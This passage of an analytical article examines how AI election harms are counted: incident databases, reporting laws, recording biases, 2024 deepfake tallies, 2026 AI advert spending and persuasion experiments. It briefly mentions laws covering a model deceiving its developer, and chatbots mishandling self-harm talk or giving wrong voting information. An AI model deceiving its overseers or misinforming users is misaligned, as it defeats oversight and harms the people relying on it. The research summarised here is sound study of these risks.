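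| Trust | A researcher thinks that such content "risks further eroding" trust | The adverts "are eroding voter trust" |
| Audience | No figure | No figure |
| Effect | No measurement for this advert | The harm is "realized and ongoing, not merely potential" |

There is almost no doubt that AI was used, because the makers labelled the video and stood by it. On harm, the entry drops the article's "could" and "risks" and so presents a risk as something that has happened. Daniel Schiff, the researcher Reuters quoted on trust, had studied thousands of deepfakes and still spoke of a risk.

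The content also makes "misinformation" a doubtful label for this video. The video falsely depicts Talarico, who never stood in front of that camera, but he had written the posts, so a viewer who concluded that he had expressed the opinion would have been right. Another advert in the article is a better case because the harm to the politician's reputation is easier to argue. In it, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, seems to admit that he has only seen a farm on Instagram.

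The software had some basis for going further. Reuters also reported that strategists and experts thought the adverts "appear to be effective", and mentioned a 2025 study in which deepfakes affected people's opinions. However, strategists have an interest in thinking that adverts work, and a study of other videos shows only what this one might do, which is the definition of a hazard. The software can draw on three articles in a cluster, so another one may have described the harm more strongly. But several of the articles may have had the same text, because newspapers reprint Reuters stories. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran this one in full.

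Based on the Reuters article, "hazard" would have been the better label for the Talarico advert. The AI Incident Database might not include the advert at all, because its guide excludes ordinary campaign material without a documented consequence and Reuters reported no official complaint. The OECD entry also dates from seven months before the election, so it could not have been evidence about the result.

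The OECD's entry *AI-Generated Deepfakes Undermine Election Integrity Worldwide*, which mentions the United States, Britain, India and South Africa, also treats examples as proof of harm. According to its machine-written reasoning, the existence of concrete examples of deepfake misuse "confirms realized harm rather than just potential risk". But these examples would exist even if nobody believed the deepfakes, so their existence cannot confirm harm. Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor's filters often let in such composite stories, although the OECD's definition of an incident requires an event or a series of events.

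### AIAAIC and the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database

AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database both take submissions from anyone, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes an editorial review in both. But AIAAIC's inclusion criteria are broader. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition of an incident, which covers any sudden occurrence that comes to public notice as "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and that does harm or could do so. The version in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) does not mention harm. Both versions include public notice, so a controversy in the press can come close to qualifying by itself.

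The repository's name covers controversies as well as incidents, and it has a separate category for broader issues. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. Agarwal and Nene examined six of the repository's entries and thought three might not count as incidents under other definitions. One was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, which is embarrassing for the journals but hard to describe as an injury to anyone.

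AIAAIC's public data include fields for the media trigger, the issue and the technology, but none for how certain a claim is. When Agarwal and Nene examined it, only premium members could see the harm data, so other readers could find a political deepfake listed without learning what harm the editors thought it had done. Agarwal and Nene recommended regular audits of AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database for misreporting and misclassification. They also found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so a case that appears in both may not have been checked twice independently.

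The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database treats harm more carefully because it doesn't require an item to have caused any. Walker, Schiff and Schiff describe the database in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024). They began collecting in June 2023 and included items dating back to 2017. They started from English-language news stories about prominent fakes and followed links to further articles and posts, a method called snowball sampling. An item qualifies if it features or comments on prominent political figures or events, so inclusion shows that a fake drew attention but doesn't imply that it did damage.

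Researchers code each item by hand, recording whether it is a deepfake or a cheapfake, whether the person who shared it presented it as real, and whether an outside source has verified it as fake or authentic. A genuine clip can therefore stay in the collection, labeled as authentic, which is useful for studying false claims that real clips are fake. Researchers also record the item's apparent purpose, such as satire or damage to a reputation, and its number of views, likes and shares.

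One field records harm that the fake depicts, such as violence in a staged scene, and another records reported real-world harm, with links to the evidence. For instance, a fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon depicts violence, and the real-world harm that followed was a dip in the US stock market. The two can easily be confused in databases that have only a single "harm" field.

The coders' evidence of real-world harm still comes from news reports, so a journalist's exaggeration can end up in the coders' record of harm. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that judging purposes and harms takes inference, and that it is hard to show a single deepfake caused a political change when people see so many messages over time. The first version of the database also covered mainly American material and left out audio, which excluded the fake Biden robocall. In 2024, reporting by the public was still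 only planned.

### Why reporting laws will not fill the gap

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could in principle give databases a better source than press coverage. Sidhu and colleagues compare the three main laws, none of which was designed with election deception in mind.

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An election deepfake might qualify under the last of these. But the duty to report falls on the providers and deployers of systems that the law classes as high-risk, and on the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. An anonymous forger is unlikely to be in either group or to file a report. The reports go to national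 authorities or the EU's AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither has a mandate to combine or publish them.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It defines a "critical safety incident" as theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. Both laws apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and neither requires the reports to be public.

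So if a company found in its logs that a customer had used its model to fake a candidate's withdrawal, it would not have to report this under either state's definition. OpenAI discloses much more about influence operations than these two laws require, and it chooses which operations to describe.

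## Which cases are recorded, and how they compare with the total

People who anonymously forge election content don't report it, so the public record of AI in elections contains only cases that someone noticed, wrote down and published. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass through to enter a database. Most of the filters tend to stop the same kinds of cases, so the harms recorded most often may not be the most common ones.

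### The six filters

The table compares two hypothetical harms that each happen 1,000 times. One is an English-language deepfake of a national candidate that spreads publicly on a large platform. The other is a cloned voice used to slander a council candidate in private messages, in a language that few fact-checkers read. The pass rates are made up, and each applies only to the cases that passed the filter above it.

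| Filter | What has to happen | Public deepfake | Private voice message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs in a form that somebody can notice | 90% pass, 900 left | 40% pass, 400 left |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises that AI was involved | 80% pass, 720 left | 30% pass, 120 left |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | 95% pass, 684 left | 50% pass, 60 left |
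| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 80% pass, 547 left | 30% pass, 18 left |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 70% pass, 383 left | 30% pass, 5 left |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 90% pass, 345 left | 80% pass, 4 left |

The database contains 345 public deepfakes and 4 private messages, a ratio of about 80 to 1, even though the two harms are equally common. Six filters each favour deepfakes by no more than 2.7 to 1, but their effects multiply to produce this gap.

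A researcher who knew the pass rates could use them to estimate the true totals, but the estimates would be unreliable. Each deepfake in the database would represent about three real ones, and each voice message about 230, so recording two more messages by chance would raise the estimate by more than 460. Nobody knows the real pass rates for election fakes, so researchers can't make even this rough correction.

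Mengesha and colleagues sort harms by how likely they are to pass through the filters and be recorded, though they do not quantify the filters. The most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and new, unmistakably involve AI, and happen to English-speaking victims with the means to make themselves heard. Harms are least likely to be recorded when they are slow, spread thinly over many people, hard to attribute to AI, and happen where nobody keeps a record. The fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly closely fits the first description, since she was a presidential candidate who complained publicly in English within hours.

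Because so many cases go unrecorded, they argue that even a database with some double entries probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of AI harm. That is fair for deaths and injuries but less safe for elections, where an entry may record a fake without any sign that it did harm, as the OECD monitor's entry on the Talarico advert does. The number of election entries is therefore not a guaranteed minimum for the number of harms.

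### Election cases that drop out

Fakes sent in private messages mostly go undetected. Nobody could count the copies of the Slovak vote-rigging recording that travelled by chain email. A person who receives a fake from a cousin may never learn that it was fake, and the people who could recognize it never see it. Mengesha and colleagues think incident reports are the wrong tool for harms this private and recommend surveys and data from the platforms instead.

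People notice covert AI-generated text but can't tell that AI wrote it. The articles by seven journalists Iran had invented lacked clues such as mismatched lips or robotic intonation, and they were identified as AI-generated only when OpenAI checked its own records. Lists of election fakes are therefore full of video, audio and images, partly because people can recognise those as AI-generated.

Incidents in local races are less likely to be disclosed and captured. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors account for 84 percent of submissions, so a fake about a school board candidate has to reach the press and then one of a fairly small group of readers. Yet local contests are a large part of politics. Downballot races, the ones below Congress and governor, took about $3 billion of the more than $12 billion spent on advertising in the 2026 American midterms, according to *How the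 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026). A fake could also affect the result most easily in a local race, because a few dozen votes can decide a council seat.

Cases in languages other than English can be missed at several stages. For a fake in a smaller language to be recorded, a local fact-checker has to expose it, a local outlet has to publish the finding, and a contributor or news service that follows that outlet has to pick it up. A few contributors to the AI Incident Database use translation software to cover foreign sources, but Mengesha and colleagues still find that databases built from news over-represent events reported in English.

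Incident reports are harder to compare with a total when the deception is deliberate. Companies usually know how many people use a product, so analysts can compare the number of accidents with that figure. But attackers don't disclose their activity, and their failures go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not classify the trend in either. Election forgeries pose the same problem. The record includes the fakes that somebody caught, but not the ones that fooled everybody or the ones that nobody bothered to share.

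The funnel describes only losses, but the record also has false entries. Several outlets called Turkey's spliced Karayılan clip a deepfake, though it needed only ordinary editing. Such mistakes count fakes made without AI as AI cases, and they are most likely in famous cases, which many people write about but few check. So the record can overstate AI's role in prominent fakes while missing it almost entirely in obscure ones.

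### Seventy-seven entries, three cases

The number of recorded AI incidents has risen steeply, and it is tempting to read the curve as a measure of growing harm. A count of this sort is really a product of three things:

recorded cases = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get recorded

If use of a technology triples, harm per use halves and journalists become twice as likely to report each harm, the number of reported incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3). Total harm has risen by only half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), and each use is safer than before.

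A real example comes from research on chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot mishandled talk of self-harm. They also searched the OECD monitor for US entries that involved chatbots or generated content and recorded death, physical injury or psychological harm. The OECD search found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and composite reports, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

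Of the 77 entries for 2025, 74 added no new individual case. Some repeated a case because the monitor's window is four days, and a death may make news when it happens, again when the family sues, and again when a judge rules. The rest were mostly stories about chatbots' general tendency to respond badly.

They also estimated the harm without relying on news. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models responded as they should. Combining these figures with web traffic and the American share of users gave an estimate of about 4 million such conversations in 2024, with bad responses in roughly 2.4 million, and about 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in roughly 4 million.

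| What they measured | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated bad responses per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | fell by 44% |

The estimates in the lower rows depend on a big assumption, that people use every chatbot as they use ChatGPT and that every chatbot responds as well as ChatGPT does. The direction is still believable, because use grew much faster than the estimated number of bad responses. Someone who looked only at the number of entries would have been wrong about whether the risk per conversation was rising or falling. The database overcounted the cases it knew about, and it also missed nearly all the bad responses, because hardly any lead to an injury or a lawsuit that a newspaper would cover.

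The ratio of 77 to 3 does not carry over to elections, and no one has published the same check for election deepfakes. Lawsuits over a death can go on for years, whereas interest in a campaign fake usually fades after the vote. But the other factor, trend stories that survey many fakes at once, is common in elections. The AI Incident Database keeps the composite *Incident 674* alongside separate entries for some of the same fakes, so a researcher who counts election entries without opening them will count those fakes twice.

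Comparing two years can remove some of these problems. If a database misses nine cases in ten every year, its trend is right even though its totals are wrong. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to absolute numbers. But it works only if the bias stays the same, and for elections it hasn't. Newsrooms looked for AI in 2024 in a way they hadn't in 2020, and the OECD changed its software in November 2024.

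### Half of 78 cases

To learn whether AI accounts for a large part of election deception, one has to compare AI cases with all the others. The best-known attempt is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For every case in Wired's AI Elections Project, a list of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024, they asked whether the maker meant to deceive and what the same content would have cost without AI.

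Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Campaigning was the most common of these uses, and in 19 of 22 campaign cases the apparent aim was to improve the campaign's own material, for example by translating a speech. Journalists in Venezuela had AI avatars read the news so that the government could not punish the presenters. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages and played them to voters in a clone of his own voice. An early version of the essay said most AI use was not deceptive, which they later corrected to half. Without four scams that used politicians' faces to steal money, the share is 39 of 74, or 53 percent.

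"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" estimated that hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor to make any of the deceptive half of Wired's cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The Biden robocall played one fixed recording, so an impressionist could have read it. Donald Trump's pictures of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" shirts could have been staged with real shirts, and two of the pictures he shared showed a real supporter. One video that Wired had listed as AI actually showed a hired actor.

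Several counts found more cheapfakes, which are made without AI, than AI content. In the 2024 American election, the News Literacy Project, an educational non-profit, found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI content. One Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1. The Turkish fact-checker Teyit had a similar experience in 2023.

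Their explanation is that making a fake was never the hard part, because it still has to reach people. The people most willing to believe and share it already agree with it and don't mind poor quality, so old footage and even video game clips work. They add that the releases of GPT-2 in 2019 and LLaMA in 2023 also raised fears of a flood of AI fakes, which did not come true, and that worry over retouched photographs led to a bill in the US Congress in 1912.

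The case against AI as the main cause of election deception in 2024 is persuasive, but several parts of the argument are weaker than the headline, "Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem". The sample consists of fakes that journalists had noticed. Translated speeches and cartoon avatars are meant to be public, while a deceptive fake succeeds by escaping notice, so the deceptive share of all AI use could be well above half. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the list may have many gaps, but reply that the German Marshall Fund's tracker had a similar number of entries, 133. The fund also collected cases from press reports, however, so the two lists would be similar in size even if the press had missed most cases.

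The label "not deceptive" also covers some uses that mislead voters. Chatbots that gave wrong answers about voting fell into this half because nobody intended the mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan say that such errors are a problem, but people who quote only the headline figure leave this out.

The cost argument applies to single items. A few hundred dollars is little to a national campaign that wants one fake, but it may be too much for somebody with a grudge against a town councillor. An impressionist also has to be found, speak the right language and keep quiet afterwards. For many items, the total cost grows. At $200 apiece, the nearly 100 articles placed by the Iranian operatives would have cost about $20,000, and the operatives would have found it hard to recruit native English writers discreetly. Even so, those articles drew few reactions, which supports the claim that distribution is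 the bottleneck.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand also has a gap. If fakes mainly reach people who already agree with them, they will convert few opponents, but they could still bring supporters out to vote, which was the strongest argument for an effect in Slovakia. Kapoor and Narayanan did not measure turnout or persuasion in any of the 78 cases. A count from 2024 also cannot settle what later tools can do. They predicted that better technology would not change their conclusion, but campaigns have since adopted it much more widely than in 2024.

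### How many fakes were there in 2024?

Other counts for 2024 are very different because they cover different things. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in that year's British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Because it counted only viral items, a fake that reached a few thousand people in one constituency would not be included.

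The International Panel on the Information Environment, an international group of scientists, surveyed 50 elections held in 2024 and found generative AI in use in 80 percent of them, with 215 incidents in total. One AI-made campaign poster would be enough to put an election among the 80 percent, so the percentage shows how widely AI was used, but not how much of any campaign consisted of it. The number of incidents looks low. It averages about four per election, while the Turing Institute found 16 in Britain alone and left out everything that did not go viral. Britain may have had more fakes than most places, but it also has many journalists and researchers who look for them in English.

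So three lists covering much the same year have 78, 133 and 215 entries. Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake sometimes catch two samples and see how many fish turn up in both. The estimate of the total is

total ≈ (size of first list × size of second list) / number on both

If 60 of Wired's 78 cases were also among the German Marshall Fund's 133, the formula would give an estimated total of 78 × 133 / 60, or about 173 cases. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. That is false for election fakes, because both lists draw on press coverage. The overlap would therefore be too large and the estimate too low, so this figure would also be only a minimum.

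Platforms can compare AI content with a total that researchers don't have. Meta reported at the end of 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. The News Literacy Project's figure of 12 percent is much higher, but the two are compatible because the News Literacy Project compares AI content only with cheapfakes, whereas Meta's total includes every kind of false post, even plain text.

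Meta's figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to check, and they can't see private chats. Meta was also adding AI tools to its products, so it had an interest in a low number. But for the true share to be, say, a quarter, fact-checkers would have had to miss AI more than 30 times as often as they missed everything else. That is hard to believe, because newsrooms were looking for deepfakes in 2024. PolitiFact, which checked claims during that year's campaign, also concluded that AI had no outsized role in spreading misinformation, and that people trying to deceive others mostly used misdescribed or staged images.

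### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

A much better total is available two years later. American political advertising is bought and sold, so companies can track nearly all of it. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, uses spending data from one such company, AdImpact, and in 2026 began recording which adverts used AI. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gave the first count in May. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) updated the count in September, and *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) updated it again in October. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

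| Date of release | AI adverts found so far | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclaimer | Adverts with a disclaimer | Adverts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 16 | 17 |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 51 | 113 |
| 15 October | 220 | over $137 million | 27% | 59 | 161 |

By 12 November the total had reached the $187 million that Deck reported. That is about 1.6 percent of AdImpact's figure of more than $12 billion for the whole cycle. Most of the AI adverts came from Republicans, but even if Republicans had paid for all of them, the adverts would have been only 3.4 percent of the $5.51 billion their side spent.

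The share grew during the year. In May, the AI adverts the project had recorded accounted for about 1 percent of the nearly $2 billion spent on races for Congress and governor. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put total spending past $7 billion by late October, which would make the AI share about 2 percent. These percentages are rough because the dates and the range of races do not match exactly.

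This money paid for showing the adverts on television and online, not for AI itself, and averaged about $620,000 per advert in October. Not all of the adverts deceived viewers. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that AI may supply anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a likeness of the candidate. One advert in the race for governor of Maine showed Barack Obama patting a Republican on the back while the Republican held a pile of cash. The total counts spending on both kinds of advert equally, so $187 million is too high as a measure of spending on deceptive adverts. It is also too low as a measure of spending on adverts that use AI, because a clean AI voice-over or an invented crowd can pass unnoticed. If the project had found only half of the money behind AI adverts, the true share would be about 3 percent, and if it had found a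 tenth, about 16 percent.

A total can also mislead if it is out of date when published. On 6 October, Salon republished *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, by two of the project's directors (Franz and Ridout, 2026). Nine days later the project announced $137 million. The $80 million closely matches the count from early September, so the $57 million increase took more than a month, not the nine days that the publication dates suggest.

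### How much of the rise is closer looking?

The Wesleyan Media Project had detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI adverts for 2024, so the ratio of more than 3,000 comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The project called its AI tracking "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, so it had not searched the 2024 adverts in the same way. It found the first 33 adverts of 2026 by following news stories about AI adverts, searching for disclaimers and watching for obvious deepfakes. Its coders had only just started and were behind on the most recent adverts. By September they were also flagging suspicious visuals, which the team then confirmed.

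That change of method shows in the table. Between May and October, adverts with a disclaimer rose from 16 to 59, or 3.7 times, while those without one rose from 17 to 161, or 9.5 times. Adverts with a disclaimer were about as easy to find in May as in October, so their increase gives a fair idea of real growth. The faster increase in adverts without one is probably due in part to the coders catching up with adverts they had missed. If 27 percent of AI adverts had carried a disclaimer in May, as in October, the 16 with disclaimers would imply a total of about 60, nearly twice the 33 on the list.

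A second explanation is that sponsors stopped labelling their AI adverts. They had a reason to, since 95 percent of likely voters in a poll said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. If so, the coders missed few AI adverts in May and all the growth was real. The figures are consistent with both explanations, and under either one there were several times as many AI adverts in October as in May. These are running totals, so some growth was certain, but a 3.7-fold increase is more than five extra months would explain. Twenty of the 33 adverts in the May count had first appeared since the start of April.

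State laws may also have made AI content easier to find. In the run-up to the 2024 vote, 16 states passed legislation on AI (Tuquero, 2024, *Not the AI election*). By October 2026, 30 states required some kind of disclaimer on AI content in political adverts (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Labelled adverts are easier to count, so some of the increase since 2024 could come from more labelling.

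Closer monitoring still can't explain most of the increase. The 2024 total could have been $187 million only if the project missed more than 99.9 percent of that year's spending on AI adverts. It certainly missed some, since Brennen and colleagues found dozens of uses of AI in American politics that are barely reflected in its figure. But even if the true total for 2024 was $5 million, a hundred times what the project detected, spending would still have grown 37-fold. Adverts that put invented words in a senator's mouth would also have made news in 2024, because reporters were eager for such stories.

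Evidence that does not depend on spotting adverts also suggests that AI use is rising. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI at work at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. Voters don't see most of this use, such as drafting emails, so the survey is stronger evidence of a rise in AI use in general than of a rise in AI adverts. It also found more daily users among Republicans than Democrats, which fits the partisan split in the adverts and makes it less likely that the split comes from where the coders looked. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the press and the public. PolitiFact sees signs that this is changing.

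The growth is real and large, but the 3,000-fold figure depends as much on the 2024 search as on the 2026 campaign. The growth is also in the kind of AI use that passes every filter most easily: adverts that campaigns paid to show to as many people as possible, in English, in the country whose elections get the most coverage. It does not show whether the adverts moved any votes. Ten days before the election, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) described their impact as yet to be seen. The project's figures cannot show whether private voice messages or covert articles grew at the same rate, because no company sells data on those.

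## What experiments show about AI and political persuasion

Counts of deepfakes and spending on AI adverts measure what forgers and campaigns produce. To find out whether any of it changes minds, researchers run experiments in which they randomly choose who sees a message, then ask those who saw it and those who didn't the same questions. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, so any difference in their attitudes or voting intentions, called the persuasion effect, is probably due to the message.

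Researchers report the persuasive effects of AI in units that are easy to confuse. An effect of one percentage point on voting intention means that one more person in a hundred intends to vote for the candidate. An effect of one point on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement means that the average answer rose by one. If everyone's rating of a policy rises from 30 to 40, the effect is ten points, but nobody has come to support the policy. Some researchers instead divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, to compare surveys that used different scales.

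### Ordinary campaigning moves few voters

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reviewed 40 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted voters by post, phone, doorstep visit or advert, and reported nine new ones run with a canvassing organisation. In the existing experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election persuaded about one voter in 800. The highest rate consistent with the data was one in 175. The average effect in the nine new experiments was zero.

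Campaigns appeared to have more effect when they contacted voters more than two months before an election. Support measured immediately afterward rose by about two percentage points, with a wide margin of error, but the gain had disappeared in the experiments that measured it again later.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the weak effect of campaigning in general elections to party labels. By the autumn of a general election, voters have heard most of the arguments, and most voters can choose by party. Ballot measures have no party label, and campaigning on them changed the votes of about three people in every hundred. The estimate for primaries was higher, at 4.5 in a hundred, but far less certain. A fake therefore has a better chance of changing votes in a referendum, a primary or a non-partisan council race than in the national contests that most of the famous incident reports describe.

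Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television and online adverts. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) filled much of that gap with 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential race. In these, 34,000 Americans watched one or two of 49 campaign adverts or, for comparison, a car insurance advert. The average campaign advert moved people's rating of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Attack adverts did about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted similarly.

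The largest effect of any advert in any week was 0.43 points on the five-point scale, according to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, a list of corrections that left the conclusions unchanged. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck pointed out that if journals had printed only the statistically significant results, readers would have seen three adverts that seemed to backfire and one that seemed to work nearly nine times as well as the average. Theorists would then have tried to explain these results. News outlets select incidents in a similar way.

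Even these small figures probably overstate the effect of adverts, because the researchers had people watch them and questioned them straight away. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) instead ran digital adverts that appeared on screens more than 1.1 million times, and compared how precincts voted. The effect on the Democratic vote share was again small. A few adverts may still do better than the average. According to Hewitt et al. (2024), it is difficult to predict which ones will persuade, so campaigns gain by testing them first, especially if they can afford to show the ones that test best widely.

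### Believing a fake and turning against its target

A deepfake might influence voters more than an advert because it shows them something that never happened. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether fake video is especially deceptive, using deepfakes they made with industry partners and a professional actor. In autumn 2020, a representative sample of 5,724 Americans looked through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. For most groups, the feed also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates. Each of these groups got the scandal in one form, either a deepfake video, audio, text or a sketch by an impersonator. Other groups saw an ordinary attack advert or only the real news.

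Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the deepfake video convinced 42 percent of the people who saw it that a made-up scandal was real, compared with 44 percent for the audio and 42 percent for the text. The video also made people think worse of Warren, but only slightly more than the audio or text did, and not significantly more than the attack advert did.

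The same participants then tried to pick out the fakes among eight news videos. Only 21 percent spotted a short deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax, while 89 percent spotted one in which Donald Trump resigned. Of the clips Washington University describes, the Trump video was the easiest to recognise and is the most similar to the fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly. But the participants knew they were looking for fakes, while Irish voters had no such warning about a clip that imitated a broadcaster they trusted.

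Fakes have improved since 2020, and their quality seems to matter. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text* describes an experiment in which 6 percent of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 percent after an audio or video deepfake and 25 percent after a better deepfake from a paid service. But the deepfakes had only a modest influence on political attitudes, and none for one of the two stories.

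People can also recognise that a video is fake and still think less of the politician in it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. In the American video, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. In the Dutch video, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

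Participants found both fake videos far less believable than genuine speeches, but still rated the two politicians lower after watching. Ratings fell most among the politicians' own supporters, since people who already disliked them had little room to rate them lower. A fact-check made viewers even less likely to believe the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage faded on its own by the end of the week.

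Whether people believe a fake and whether it does harm need separate evidence. A fake that most viewers recognise may still do harm, and thousands of people may believe one without changing their opinion of the candidate. *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment with 802 people, measured both, because asking only whether a video was credible misses its effect on attitudes. Timing also matters because the effects fade quickly. An effect that lasts less than a week matters little months before polling day, but the Slovak vote-rigging recording appeared two days before the election.

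### What labels do

Many American states require disclaimers on AI adverts, but labelling written arguments as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in an experiment by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. The experiment gave 1,601 Americans a text by the AI model GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were led to believe that a human policy expert had, and a third group was told nothing about the author.

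Support rose by 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale after people read the text. The AI label made no detectable difference, although nearly 95 percent of the people who saw it believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label could still have reduced the rise by up to 1.7 points or increased it by up to 2. The rise was not measured against a group that read nothing, so part of it may come from people adjusting their answers to suit a text that researchers had just given them.

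In an interview for Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Scott Brennen described an online experiment by his team at New York University. It involved more than 1,000 people and used adverts for pretend candidates, some of which carried an AI label. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, the labels mostly hurt the candidates, even where the use of AI was harmless. When a labelled advert attacked an opponent, viewers rated the opponent as more trustworthy than the candidate who made the advert.

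Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found viewers trusted adverts less when they carried an AI disclaimer, even if the adverts contained no AI content. Consultants make these adverts and have a commercial reason to dislike disclaimers, but their finding agrees with the university team's.

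These results can be reconciled with those of Gallegos and colleagues. Readers can find the facts in a policy text convincing whoever wrote them, but viewers of a campaign advert have to decide whether to trust its sponsor, and the label gives them a reason to distrust the sponsor.

In practice, most voters see no label on AI-made campaign material. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that detection software flagged 7.6 percent of text samples and 6.1 percent of images from American campaigns as AI-made, and that campaigns had disclosed almost none of it. State election laws on AI made little or no difference to the amount flagged. Many of the flags may be false alarms, since a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would account for most of them.

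### Conversations with chatbots

The largest persuasion effects come from conversations, in which an AI model can respond to each objection. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was instructed to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to that person's political preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

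The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. In all, more than 5,800 people discussed candidates and 500 discussed the ballot measure, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*.

The AI conversations shifted opinions even among people with strong party loyalties. They especially softened opposition voters' views, such as Trump supporters' view of Harris, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. About a third of the shift remained when the team contacted participants again weeks later. Vargiu and Nai thought that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from the modest shifts found in earlier research.

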